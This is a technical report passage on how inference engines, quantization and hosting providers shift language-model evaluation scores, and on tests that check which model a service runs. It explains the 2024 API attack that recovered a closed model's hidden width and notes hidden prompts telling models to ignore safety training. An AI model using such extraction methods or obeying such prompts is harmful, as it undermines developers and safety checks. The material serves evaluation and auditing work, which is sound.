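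Readers of published results often can't check for such problems. Pape and colleagues used a language model to screen more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences and found 9,018 that ran open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, 36% named the inference engine. They conclude that authors rarely report the inference stack. Their counts suggest a slightly better situation, because 3,860 of the papers linked to code with a list of software dependencies, from which a reader may be able to identify the engine.

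### Flipped grades and steady averages

A score can also stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. The flip rate is the share of test items whose grade changes between right and wrong when only the serving setup changes. Rane (2026) measured it in *Exact on Paper* for one model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, on 3,380 items from five benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and programming. Rane ran a reference setup in vLLM five times, three after a fresh start and two with the same requests in a different order, and did nine further runs that each changed one feature of that setup.

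Seven of those features, including prefix caching and three kinds of speculative decoding, would leave the output unchanged if arithmetic were exact. Each flipped between 1.47% and 1.78% of grades. Reordering the requests flipped 1.72%, so these features had about the same effect as ordinary changes in traffic. An 8-bit key-value cache flipped 3.36%, about as many as 8-bit weights did.

Accuracy stayed within one point of the reference in every case. Compared with the first reference run, the 8-bit cache turned 63 wrong answers into right ones and 61 right answers into wrong ones, so 124 answers flipped for a net gain of two. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, saw the same pattern on a larger scale with Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that chooses between fixed options. One 4-bit version changed 1,000 of 31,275 decisions, of which 436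 got worse, 430 got better, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another.

### Why the two studies differ so much

Pape and colleagues report a shift of 16.6 points, while Rane's largest change in accuracy is 0.42. The two results are compatible because the shift Pape and colleagues found came mostly from hidden defaults that pushed answers in one direction, while Rane's change came from rounding, which pushes answers in both directions.

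If each flip is equally likely to help or hurt, the typical net change is roughly the square root of the number of flips. Reordering flipped about 58 of Rane's 3,380 items, so a typical net change would be about 8 questions, or 0.2 points. With Ollama, about 360 of the DeepSeek model's 1,319 answers differed from the reference. Balanced flips would typically have moved the score by at most 19 questions, or 1.4 points, but the model lost 219 questions.

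The size of the test also matters. When Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimizations on GPQA Diamond, the 198 science questions mentioned earlier, scores shifted by at most 3.54 points, or seven questions. If 40 of the 198 answers had flipped at random, a net change of six would be typical. No single optimization consistently raised or lowered scores across their tests, which also suggests noise.

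Blagojevich and Sunderland changed inference engines while keeping the questions in one fixed format, and only 0.5% to 0.7% of Clef's decisions changed. This is probably near the low end for engine changes, because Clef picks an option directly, without a chain of thought that could diverge.

Evaluators who run a model on their own machines should first check the exact tokens it receives and the decoding settings in use, because errors there can be large and are easy to correct.

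### When one success is the finding

Flips between right and wrong answers matter little when they balance out and the evaluation measures how often a customer gets a right answer. But tests for dangerous abilities are often meant to show whether the model can do a particular thing at all. Suppose a model breaks into one of 50 test networks. A change in cache precision could turn that success into a failure. The score would fall by only 2 percentage points, from 2% to zero, but the evaluator would now report that the model could not break into any network.

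Losing a success because of a change in inference software or numerical precision is more misleading than gaining one, because a measured score is usually only a lower bound on what the weights can do.

Rare successes are also more likely to flip than the average item. In Rane's data, the 10% of items where competing tokens were most closely matched accounted for 70% of the flips from the seven nominally exact features. About 12% of those items flipped, seven times the average rate. Flips were also more common on tasks with long outputs. The same features flipped 4.5% to 6.5% of grades on a set of hard maths problems, but under 0.5% on multiple-choice knowledge questions. A difficult task that a model only just completes is likely to resemble the maths problems.

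Evaluators can address rounding noise by running each dangerous task many times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a single run misses the ability 90% of the time, while 20 runs miss it about 12% of the time. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of quantization, which can change the success rate. If lower precision cut the rate from 10% to 5%, 20 runs would miss the ability 36% of the time.

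### How far the results carry over to frontier systems

Much of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones whose dangerous abilities matter most, but larger open models are affected too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GSM8K at three levels of server load. With standard settings, load alone changed the text of 790 of 1,319 solutions from Qwen3-30B and 484 from Llama 3.1 70B. The final answer changed on 33 problems for Qwen and 16 for Llama.

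| What changed | Model | What was compared | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start of the engine | Qwen3 4B (Rane) | Grades | 1.4% |
| Order of requests | Qwen3 4B (Rane) | Grades | 1.7% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | Qwen3 4B (Rane) | Grades | 3.4% |
| Server load | Qwen3-30B (Xin and colleagues) | Final answers | 2.5% |
| Server load | Llama 3.1 70B (Xin and colleagues) | Final answers | 1.2% |
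| Engine, both in 16 bits | Clef 27B (Blagojevich and Sunderland) | Chosen options | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| 8-bit weights | Clef 27B (Blagojevich and Sunderland) | Chosen options | 1.0% to 1.6% |
| 4-bit weights | Clef 27B (Blagojevich and Sunderland) | Chosen options | 3.5% to 5.7% |

Average scores suggest that large models tolerate quantization well. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) compares the official 8-bit version of DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) with a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version's score fell from 95.4 to 94.2 on one maths benchmark, stayed at 80.0 on AIME 2024, and fell from 69.7 to 69.2 on GPQA Diamond. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarizes tests by Kurtic and colleagues, who found no measurable loss from 8-bit floating-point weights and activations in Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters.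 On agentic tasks, quantization can raise or lower scores. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), 8-bit versions of two smaller Qwen3 models did slightly better than the originals, but the 8-bit Llama 4 Maverick did worse. Because all of these results are averages, they don't rule out that many individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

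Some frontier-scale models don't have a 16-bit original to compare against. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a key-value cache stored mostly in 8 bits. Rane's 3.36% doesn't apply to such a model, because the 8-bit cache is its normal configuration.

Outsiders can't rerun a test on a closed model with a different engine or precision, so any figure for the effect of these choices is an extrapolation. Rounding surely affects closed models too, since they also run on hardware that rounds. Serious template errors are less likely on a developer's own service, where one company controls both the model and the engine. The size of the rounding effect is harder to predict. Rane notes that larger models have wider margins on easy items but write longer outputs on hard ones, and did not test which matters more. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to diverge, but it can also run its own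 tests and recover from a bad step. I expect frontier scores to move little on large benchmarks, and individual results on hard tasks to remain unstable.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. vLLM and SGLang both offer a mode that uses them. When Rane repeated the whole experiment in this mode, the output matched the reference text on every item after restarts, with reordered requests, and with each of the seven nominally exact features. The 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of grades, so those flips come from precision, not batching. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a similar test with eight programs sending requests at once. Labels changed on 5 of 70 prompts for Gemma 4 31B and 4 of 57 for Qwen3-32B with ordinary kernels, and on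 none with batch-invariant ones.

Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a model down differ widely. Rane's runs were about 4% slower, on a GPU that was also doing other work. The Gemma test took 65.9 minutes instead of 55.9. In an experiment from *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed a repeatable answer to ten ordinary requests already running cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. On servers with several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token, with the worst figures on servers whose queues kept growing. Their own method keeps the fast kernels but stops the engine from choosing between them according to the batch, and it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *DeepSeek-V4* reports minimal overhead for kernels its developer built for the purpose.

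These kernels help an evaluator most when comparing two setups, because one run of each is then enough to attribute every flip to the change in setup. Without the kernels, the noise is hard to measure. One pair of Rane's restarts differed on 25 items and another on 62, so Rane recommends at least three reference runs. The kernels guarantee repeatable results only for the same hardware arrangement and engine version. Repeatable results can still be a poor measure of ability, since a hidden start token would lower the score by the same amount every time.

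## Hosting differences and tests of which model is served

An evaluator who rents a model usually can't check the exact tokens the model receives or its decoding settings, and the provider can change much more than these. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3.1 in the last quarter of 2025. They all used the same model name, but each service could have its own reply limit, template, precision and filters.

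### What providers change under one name

Epoch AI measured how hosting affects scores by changing only the provider. It ran five open-weight models on the GPQA-Diamond science questions and averaged four runs. It also ran one of them, GLM-4.6, on tau-bench Retail, a customer-service test in which a second model plays the customer. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the size of the difference varied by model.

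Some of the lost points came from replies that never arrived or stopped early. Several providers returned rate-limit errors, refusing requests because they had received too many. Others sent empty replies, or cut replies off before the maximum length they advertised, even when the request set a higher limit. The model gpt-oss 120B needs room for more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly, so Epoch AI dropped the providers that allowed less.

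A dropped setting is harder to notice because the reply looks normal. The model gpt-oss has three levels of reasoning effort, but on Amazon Bedrock it performed the same at all three because the aggregator OpenRouter did not pass the setting on correctly. An evaluator who tested only the highest level would have seen a plausible score and no error message.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a provider fails on 10% of them even after the retries, this rule gives a score of 72%. That score fairly describes what a customer gets, but it understates what the weights can do by 8 points. For its public results, however, Epoch AI normally clears all errors before reporting a score. Evaluators who can't clear the errors should at least report them separately.

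Providers also served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than they served the established Qwen3. Such bugs tend to disappear in the months after a release, but evaluators want results in the first days. Early scores for open-weight models are therefore more likely than later ones to be too low.

Li and colleagues found providers that answered a failed request with an empty reply and status code 200, which means success. A simple test program would miss the failure and record a blank answer, which the grader would mark wrong. Some providers were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%, which matters when a test has a time limit. Providers also differed in how much text a model could take in, so a long task might fit on only some services.

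Li and colleagues drew their data from AI Ping, a routing service that several of them work on. They didn't publish the threshold for a slow response, compare the quality of the answers, or verify which weights each provider ran. Their study is good evidence that services differ, but it doesn't show how much those differences change a capability score.

Routing can send the requests in one test to several providers. On AI Ping, 77.1% of default routing configurations favoured performance, so an evaluator who keeps such a default may get answers from whichever provider is fastest at that moment. Routing can also save money. Sending about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests to cheaper providers cost 37.8% less than at official prices.

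Some changes alter the instructions or the model itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, the hidden text that precedes a user's message. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In January 2026, the provider Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, noticed the switch from outside the company and then found it in the public changelog. An evaluator who reran an old script without reading the changelog would have published the Ministral model's score as Mistral-7B's.

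### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

A developer's own service can also run a model badly by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

The routing bug began on 5 August, sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change at Anthropic on 29 August made it much more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was far rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

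On 25 August Anthropic introduced two more bugs on its TPUs (Google's AI chips). One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The other was a change that exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chip. With certain batch sizes, this fault could exclude the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

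Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, and the fix reached the last platform on 18 September. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouting made a request 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. Even if 16% were misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points, less than the standard error of 3.5 points in the earlier 200-task example. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms,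 and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

The routing was "sticky", so once a user reached a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. A single evaluation could therefore have had far more or far fewer bad replies than average, and repeating it immediately might have given the same misleading result. Evaluators can reduce this risk by spreading runs over several days and recording the date and platform of each. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

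### Testing a provider against a reference copy

The obvious tests of which model is being served work poorly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify themselves. The models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size or whether they were quantized, less than 5% of the time. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama 3 70B averaged 78.2% in full precision and 77.8% in 8 bits.

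Better tests compare the provider's output with that of a reference copy, the model's public weights running on the evaluator's own machine. The evaluator then calculates how likely the observed difference would be if the provider's model and the reference copy were the same. The power of such a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only text. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the provider and the reference copy, collects several replies to each, and computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

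$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the provider, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the reference copy, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. If two replies from the same source agree in 20 positions on average, and two from different sources agree in 17, the squared distance is $20+20-34=6$. To judge whether 6 is large, the evaluator shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least that far apart. This comparison could in principle miss some differences entirely, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin expected it to work better on small samples than methods that can in principle detect any difference.

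The test loses power when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's replies with replies from its 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the provider only once, so that the queries look like ordinary traffic. The reference copy answers the same prompt 100 times. Each reply gets a score based on how highly the reference model ranks each of its tokens among the possible next tokens. The provider's reply then gets a percentile $r$ among the 100 reference replies. If the models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how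 far they depart from this:

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $r_{(1)}$ is the lowest of the $n$ percentiles, $r_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, with one percentile for each prompt.

In most comparisons, this test had more power than the maximum mean discrepancy test with the same number of queries to the provider. It reliably detected hidden prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training, but it mostly failed to detect 8-bit versions. For two of the three models, its average power on 8-bit versions was 0.049, no better than the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows.

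Token probabilities reveal much more than text, since a small change in the weights shifts every probability even if the chosen token stays the same. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. The evaluator repeats this ten times on each side and computes

$$S=\frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

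where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ on the two sides and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens seen. Shuffling again shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce. The test can pick up a single step of fine-tuning. Its main weakness is that few services return the necessary numbers. In a survey of OpenRouter, Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.)

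Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get more out of plain text by removing the randomness. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's raw score, or logit, and taking the largest total. The random numbers come from a seed. An evaluator who knows the seed can regenerate them and work out which token the reference copy would have picked. The method, Token-DiFR, measures the gap between that token $\hat t$ and the provider's token $t^*$:

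$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit in the reference copy, $g$ the random number and $T$ the temperature, which sets how much randomness the engine uses. The gap is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% do when the provider runs the model correctly. A small gap suggests that rounding tipped a near tie, and a large gap suggests a different model or setting. The evaluator caps extreme gaps and averages over many tokens. The reference copy can process a finished reply in a single pass, so checking costs much less than writing the reply again.

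The method requires the provider to accept a seed and reveal how it samples, unless the evaluator sets the temperature to zero, where sampling doesn't use random numbers. But if the evaluator tests only at temperature zero, a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding.

| Test | What the provider must supply | Size of one test | Detection |
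|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Text | 100 replies in Zhu and colleagues' comparison | Average power of 0.21 to 0.63 against 4-bit versions |
| Rank-based uniformity | Text | 100 replies, plus 10,000 from the reference copy | Average power of 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 one-token replies from each side | AUC of 0.92 over 290 altered models |
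| Token-DiFR | Text, and a seed unless the temperature is zero | About 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, 1,000 to 5,000 for an 8-bit key-value cache | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights |

Average power here is the test's power averaged over every share of swapped replies, from none to all. AUC is the chance that the test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two measures are not comparable, and the experiments used different alterations. All the models in the table had 30 billion parameters or fewer.

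Tests on ordinary text may reveal little about how well a provider handles tool calls, which matter most for agents. Karvonen and colleagues cite checks by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some providers' tool-calling behaviour was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the tools chosen by a provider's model with those chosen by a reference copy. For one prompt and two tools, a 70–30 split from the reference copy and a 60–40 split from the provider would differ by $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$.

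### A difference is not always a loss of quality

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to audit five public services that host Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and collected about 500,000 tokens. For comparison, they ran four versions on their own machines: one in 16 bits, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit key-value cache and one with 4-bit weights.

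Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit version and the one with the 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertises. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of the version with 8-bit weights, also as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the 16-bit reference. Karvonen and colleagues found that Cerebras and DeepInfra probably diverged because they used an older chat template with an older system prompt. They warn that a high score is evidence of a different specification, not necessarily of worse quality.

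Their own controlled runs support the warning. With Qwen3-30B, an unquantized copy running in the Hugging Face library had an average gap of 0.06 from the vLLM reference, slightly more than the 0.05 of the 4-bit version. Anyone who judged by the average gap alone would have taken a legitimate setup for a heavily quantized one.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar case in their audit of live services. The maximum mean discrepancy test flagged Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

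An old template can still affect scores, though. The hidden start token in Ollama was also only a difference in the prompt, and it lowered a model's score on maths problems by several points. A flagged provider therefore needs a second check, in which the evaluator runs some of the actual tasks on both the provider and the reference copy and compares the grades. The reverse error is also possible, because a provider could recognise questions from a well-known benchmark, answer those with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. The benchmark score would then be accurate for the genuine model but not for the service users normally get.

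An evaluator who wants to know what the weights can do, and has enough hardware, can avoid most of the uncertainty from hosting differences by running the model locally. Tests of which model is served are more useful when the model is too large for the evaluator's hardware, because the evaluator can briefly rent a machine and generate a few thousand tokens to use as the reference.

### Detecting changes in closed models

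People outside the developer have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can't test whether the service matches the intended weights. They can still test whether the service has changed by sending the same probes repeatedly and comparing the new replies with earlier ones.

Log probability tracking works this way too. Chauvin and colleagues used it to probe 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they contacted several providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

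Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which is more than the mix of endpoints would explain. The endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in a combined 11.3 years of observation, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. Those at the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. This is somewhat reassuring about closed models with a fixed version name, but the threshold for reporting a change was high, so small changes could have gone unreported.

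Many closed services don't return token probabilities, but B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text they return. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, the same kind of near tie that makes scores unstable. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the weights becomes very easy to detect from a prompt with an exact tie and almost impossible to detect from one with a clear favourite.

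To find such prompts, the evaluator sends many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The evaluator then samples five of them 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers, and later checks each with three new samples. Averaging over five prompts reduces false alarms, which would be common with a single prompt because three samples from an even two-way tie all agree a quarter of the time. On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the maximum mean discrepancy, when each cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

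Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to Ministral. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, during a period when Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1. Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap, but nobody has confirmed it.

Evaluators could run probes like these before, during and after a test, and discard or separate the results if something changed. The probes can't identify what changed, which might be the model, the GPU or the system prompt, or show that the service was running the right model at the start. They can also miss a rare fault. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing bug, 15 independent probes have an 89% chance of missing it.

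It is unclear how well B3IT would work on the most capable closed models. A separate search for near-tied prompts succeeded on up to 78% of 131 endpoints, but it included only cheap services. It failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Providers can also block short probes. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

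### Hardware attestation

A provider that wants to prove what it is running can use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware measures the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result. The customer compares the signed measurement with the one published for the expected model. NVIDIA supports the technique on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

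Cai and colleagues measured how much hardware-based protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU. With 64 requests at a time, protection cut throughput by about 3% and delayed the first token by 16%. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. The 3% figure would matter most to a busy provider. Purely mathematical proofs, which need no special hardware, are far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation.

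Attestation could also work for closed models. A developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights without releasing them, and an evaluator could then confirm that customers are served the same weights it tested. The customer would have to trust the hardware maker, and someone would have to inspect the serving software, which is easiest if it is open source. Providers would also have to adopt attestation, which Cai and colleagues consider the main obstacle. Attestation still wouldn't have caught Anthropic's compiler bug, because the bug was in the software that Anthropic itself had deployed.

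## Undisclosed architecture and training

Attestation can confirm that a service runs the expected weights without revealing anything about them. Developers of closed models rarely disclose a model's size, how much computation its training took or which tools it was trained to use. Some of these facts help an outsider predict what the model can do, while others help with elicitation by suggesting a better way to run the test. For example, an evaluator who learns that training took $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations can expect a strong model but still doesn't know how to prompt it. If the evaluator also learns that the model was trained to edit files with a particular command, they can include that command in the harness.

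| Undisclosed fact | Main use | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and harness used in training | Elicitation | Which of several harnesses scores best |
| Handling of long contexts | Elicitation | Accuracy at each length |
| Hidden attempts or agents | Interpreting the score | Weak clues from delay and billing |
| Total and active parameters | Prediction | Rough estimates from price, speed and recall |
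| Training compute | Prediction | Rough estimates from hardware |
| Pretraining loss | Prediction | Almost nothing unless the developer publishes it |

### Training tools and long contexts

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Many of these tasks take place in practice environments with their own tools. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

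A test that differs from the tasks a model practiced in training may miss much of what training achieved. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for signs that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, and found them in all but one. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on that setup. An evaluator who relied on WeirdML V2 alone might have concluded that progress was steady while it was speeding up on the other three measures.

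The advertised context length is also a rough guide to how much text the model can use. Some architectures let each token draw on every earlier one, while others save memory by limiting many layers to recent text or to a small selection of earlier tokens. The service may also summarise old text before the model sees it. An evaluator who knew these details could decide whether to send a whole codebase or have the harness keep short notes. Without them, the evaluator can test the model by placing a fact at various depths in a long text and asking for it, but a model that finds a single fact may still fail to combine several from different parts of the text.

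### Several attempts behind one request

A service that makes several hidden attempts can return the most common answer, without needing a test to pick the best one. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote over nine attempts is right 73% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers the success rate to 27%. Voting therefore makes a model look more consistent, but it can't recover a correct answer that the model rarely finds. It is also hard to apply to a long program or a laboratory plan, because no two attempts match.

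xAI advertised Grok 4 Heavy in 2025 as several agents working on one question and comparing their answers. Descriptions of some other products are less specific. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, by thetranscriptdesk, outlines an interview in which the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Thinking is more test-time compute, meaning computation spent on answering. The extra compute could go to one longer chain of thought or several parallel ones.

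Billing sometimes suggests that a service is running several streams in parallel. If a model normally writes 100 tokens a second, 40,000 tokens should take nearly seven minutes. A service that bills for 40,000 tokens and replies within one minute is probably running at least seven streams, unless it has moved to faster hardware. This inference isn't possible if the service doesn't bill for hidden tokens.

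The effect on a broad average may be small. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, o3 scores 147.1 and o3-pro 147.5, while GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro 150.3. The intervals for o3 and o3-pro each contain the other model's score. However, an average can hide larger gains on the hardest tasks, which matter most for misuse. Someone with stolen weights would also have to build the system that runs and combines the attempts.

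### Hidden width and the 2024 attack

Until 2024, outsiders could measure one architectural number of some closed models exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the hidden width, which is the length of the list of numbers a model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. Call that list $h$ and its length $d$. The last layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

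$$z = Wh.$$

The result $z$ holds $V$ scores, but it is always a linear combination of the $d$ columns of $W$. The score vectors therefore span at most $d$ dimensions, however many prompts the attacker sends.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how this gives the width away. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden states $(2,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(4,7)$ produce the scores $(2,1,3,1)$, $(1,3,4,-2)$ and $(4,7,11,-3)$. An attacker sees only the scores, but can work out that the last list equals the first plus twice the second. More prompts would only give other combinations of the first two lists, so the width must be two. Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more and a width $d$ in the thousands, so the attacker needs somewhat more than $d$ complete score vectors.

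The APIs of the time returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they let users add a bias to any token, which could push it into the visible list. Carlini and colleagues repeated this across tokens to reconstruct complete vectors. For under $20, they extracted the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

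OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack much harder, and users could no longer combine the bias with log probabilities in the same way.

A model's width alone does not determine its parameter count. A standard dense transformer has roughly $12Ld^2$ parameters, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. A width of 4,096 therefore gives 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers and 12.9 billion with 64. The total is far higher in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the weights. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token.

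### Estimating size from price, speed and recall

Outsiders now depend on indirect evidence. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used prices and speeds to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and warned that the figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

The speed estimate works because the hardware has to read every active weight from memory to write a token. For example, a server that reads 20 terabytes a second and writes 100 tokens a second for each user can read at most 200 gigabytes per token, which is 200 billion active parameters at 8 bits each. At 4 bits, the limit is 400 billion, and if speculative decoding also yields 2.5 tokens per pass, the limit rises to a trillion. But if the hardware reaches only half its peak speed, the 8-bit figure falls to 100 billion. An outsider can't check any of these assumptions, and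 the resulting estimates span a factor of ten. When a mixture-of-experts model serves customers in batches, their tokens use different experts, so the server may read most of the weights at every step, and its speed then reflects something between the active and total parameter counts.

Price is even weaker evidence of a model's size. If a new model costs five times as much as the old one, it may be five times larger, or the developer may have raised its profit margin. The same weights can also cost much less from one provider than another, as in Li and colleagues' data.

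Recall of obscure facts depends more on the total parameter count, because storing facts takes capacity. An evaluator can ask open-weight models of known size about little-known people and places, fit a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their size, and use it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. Suppose accuracy rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in size, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% range for the closed model's size then runs from about 0.22 to 4.5 times the estimate. The model would look larger if its training data happened to cover the questions or if it used an undisclosed web search, and smaller if it declined to guess.

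### Training compute

For a dense model, training compute is about $6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP), where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Outsiders usually know neither, so they estimate compute from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training used 30% to 50% of that capacity, the total was between $1.8\times10^{25}$ and $3.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP. This range is fairly narrow only because the leaked data included the number of GPUs and the training time.

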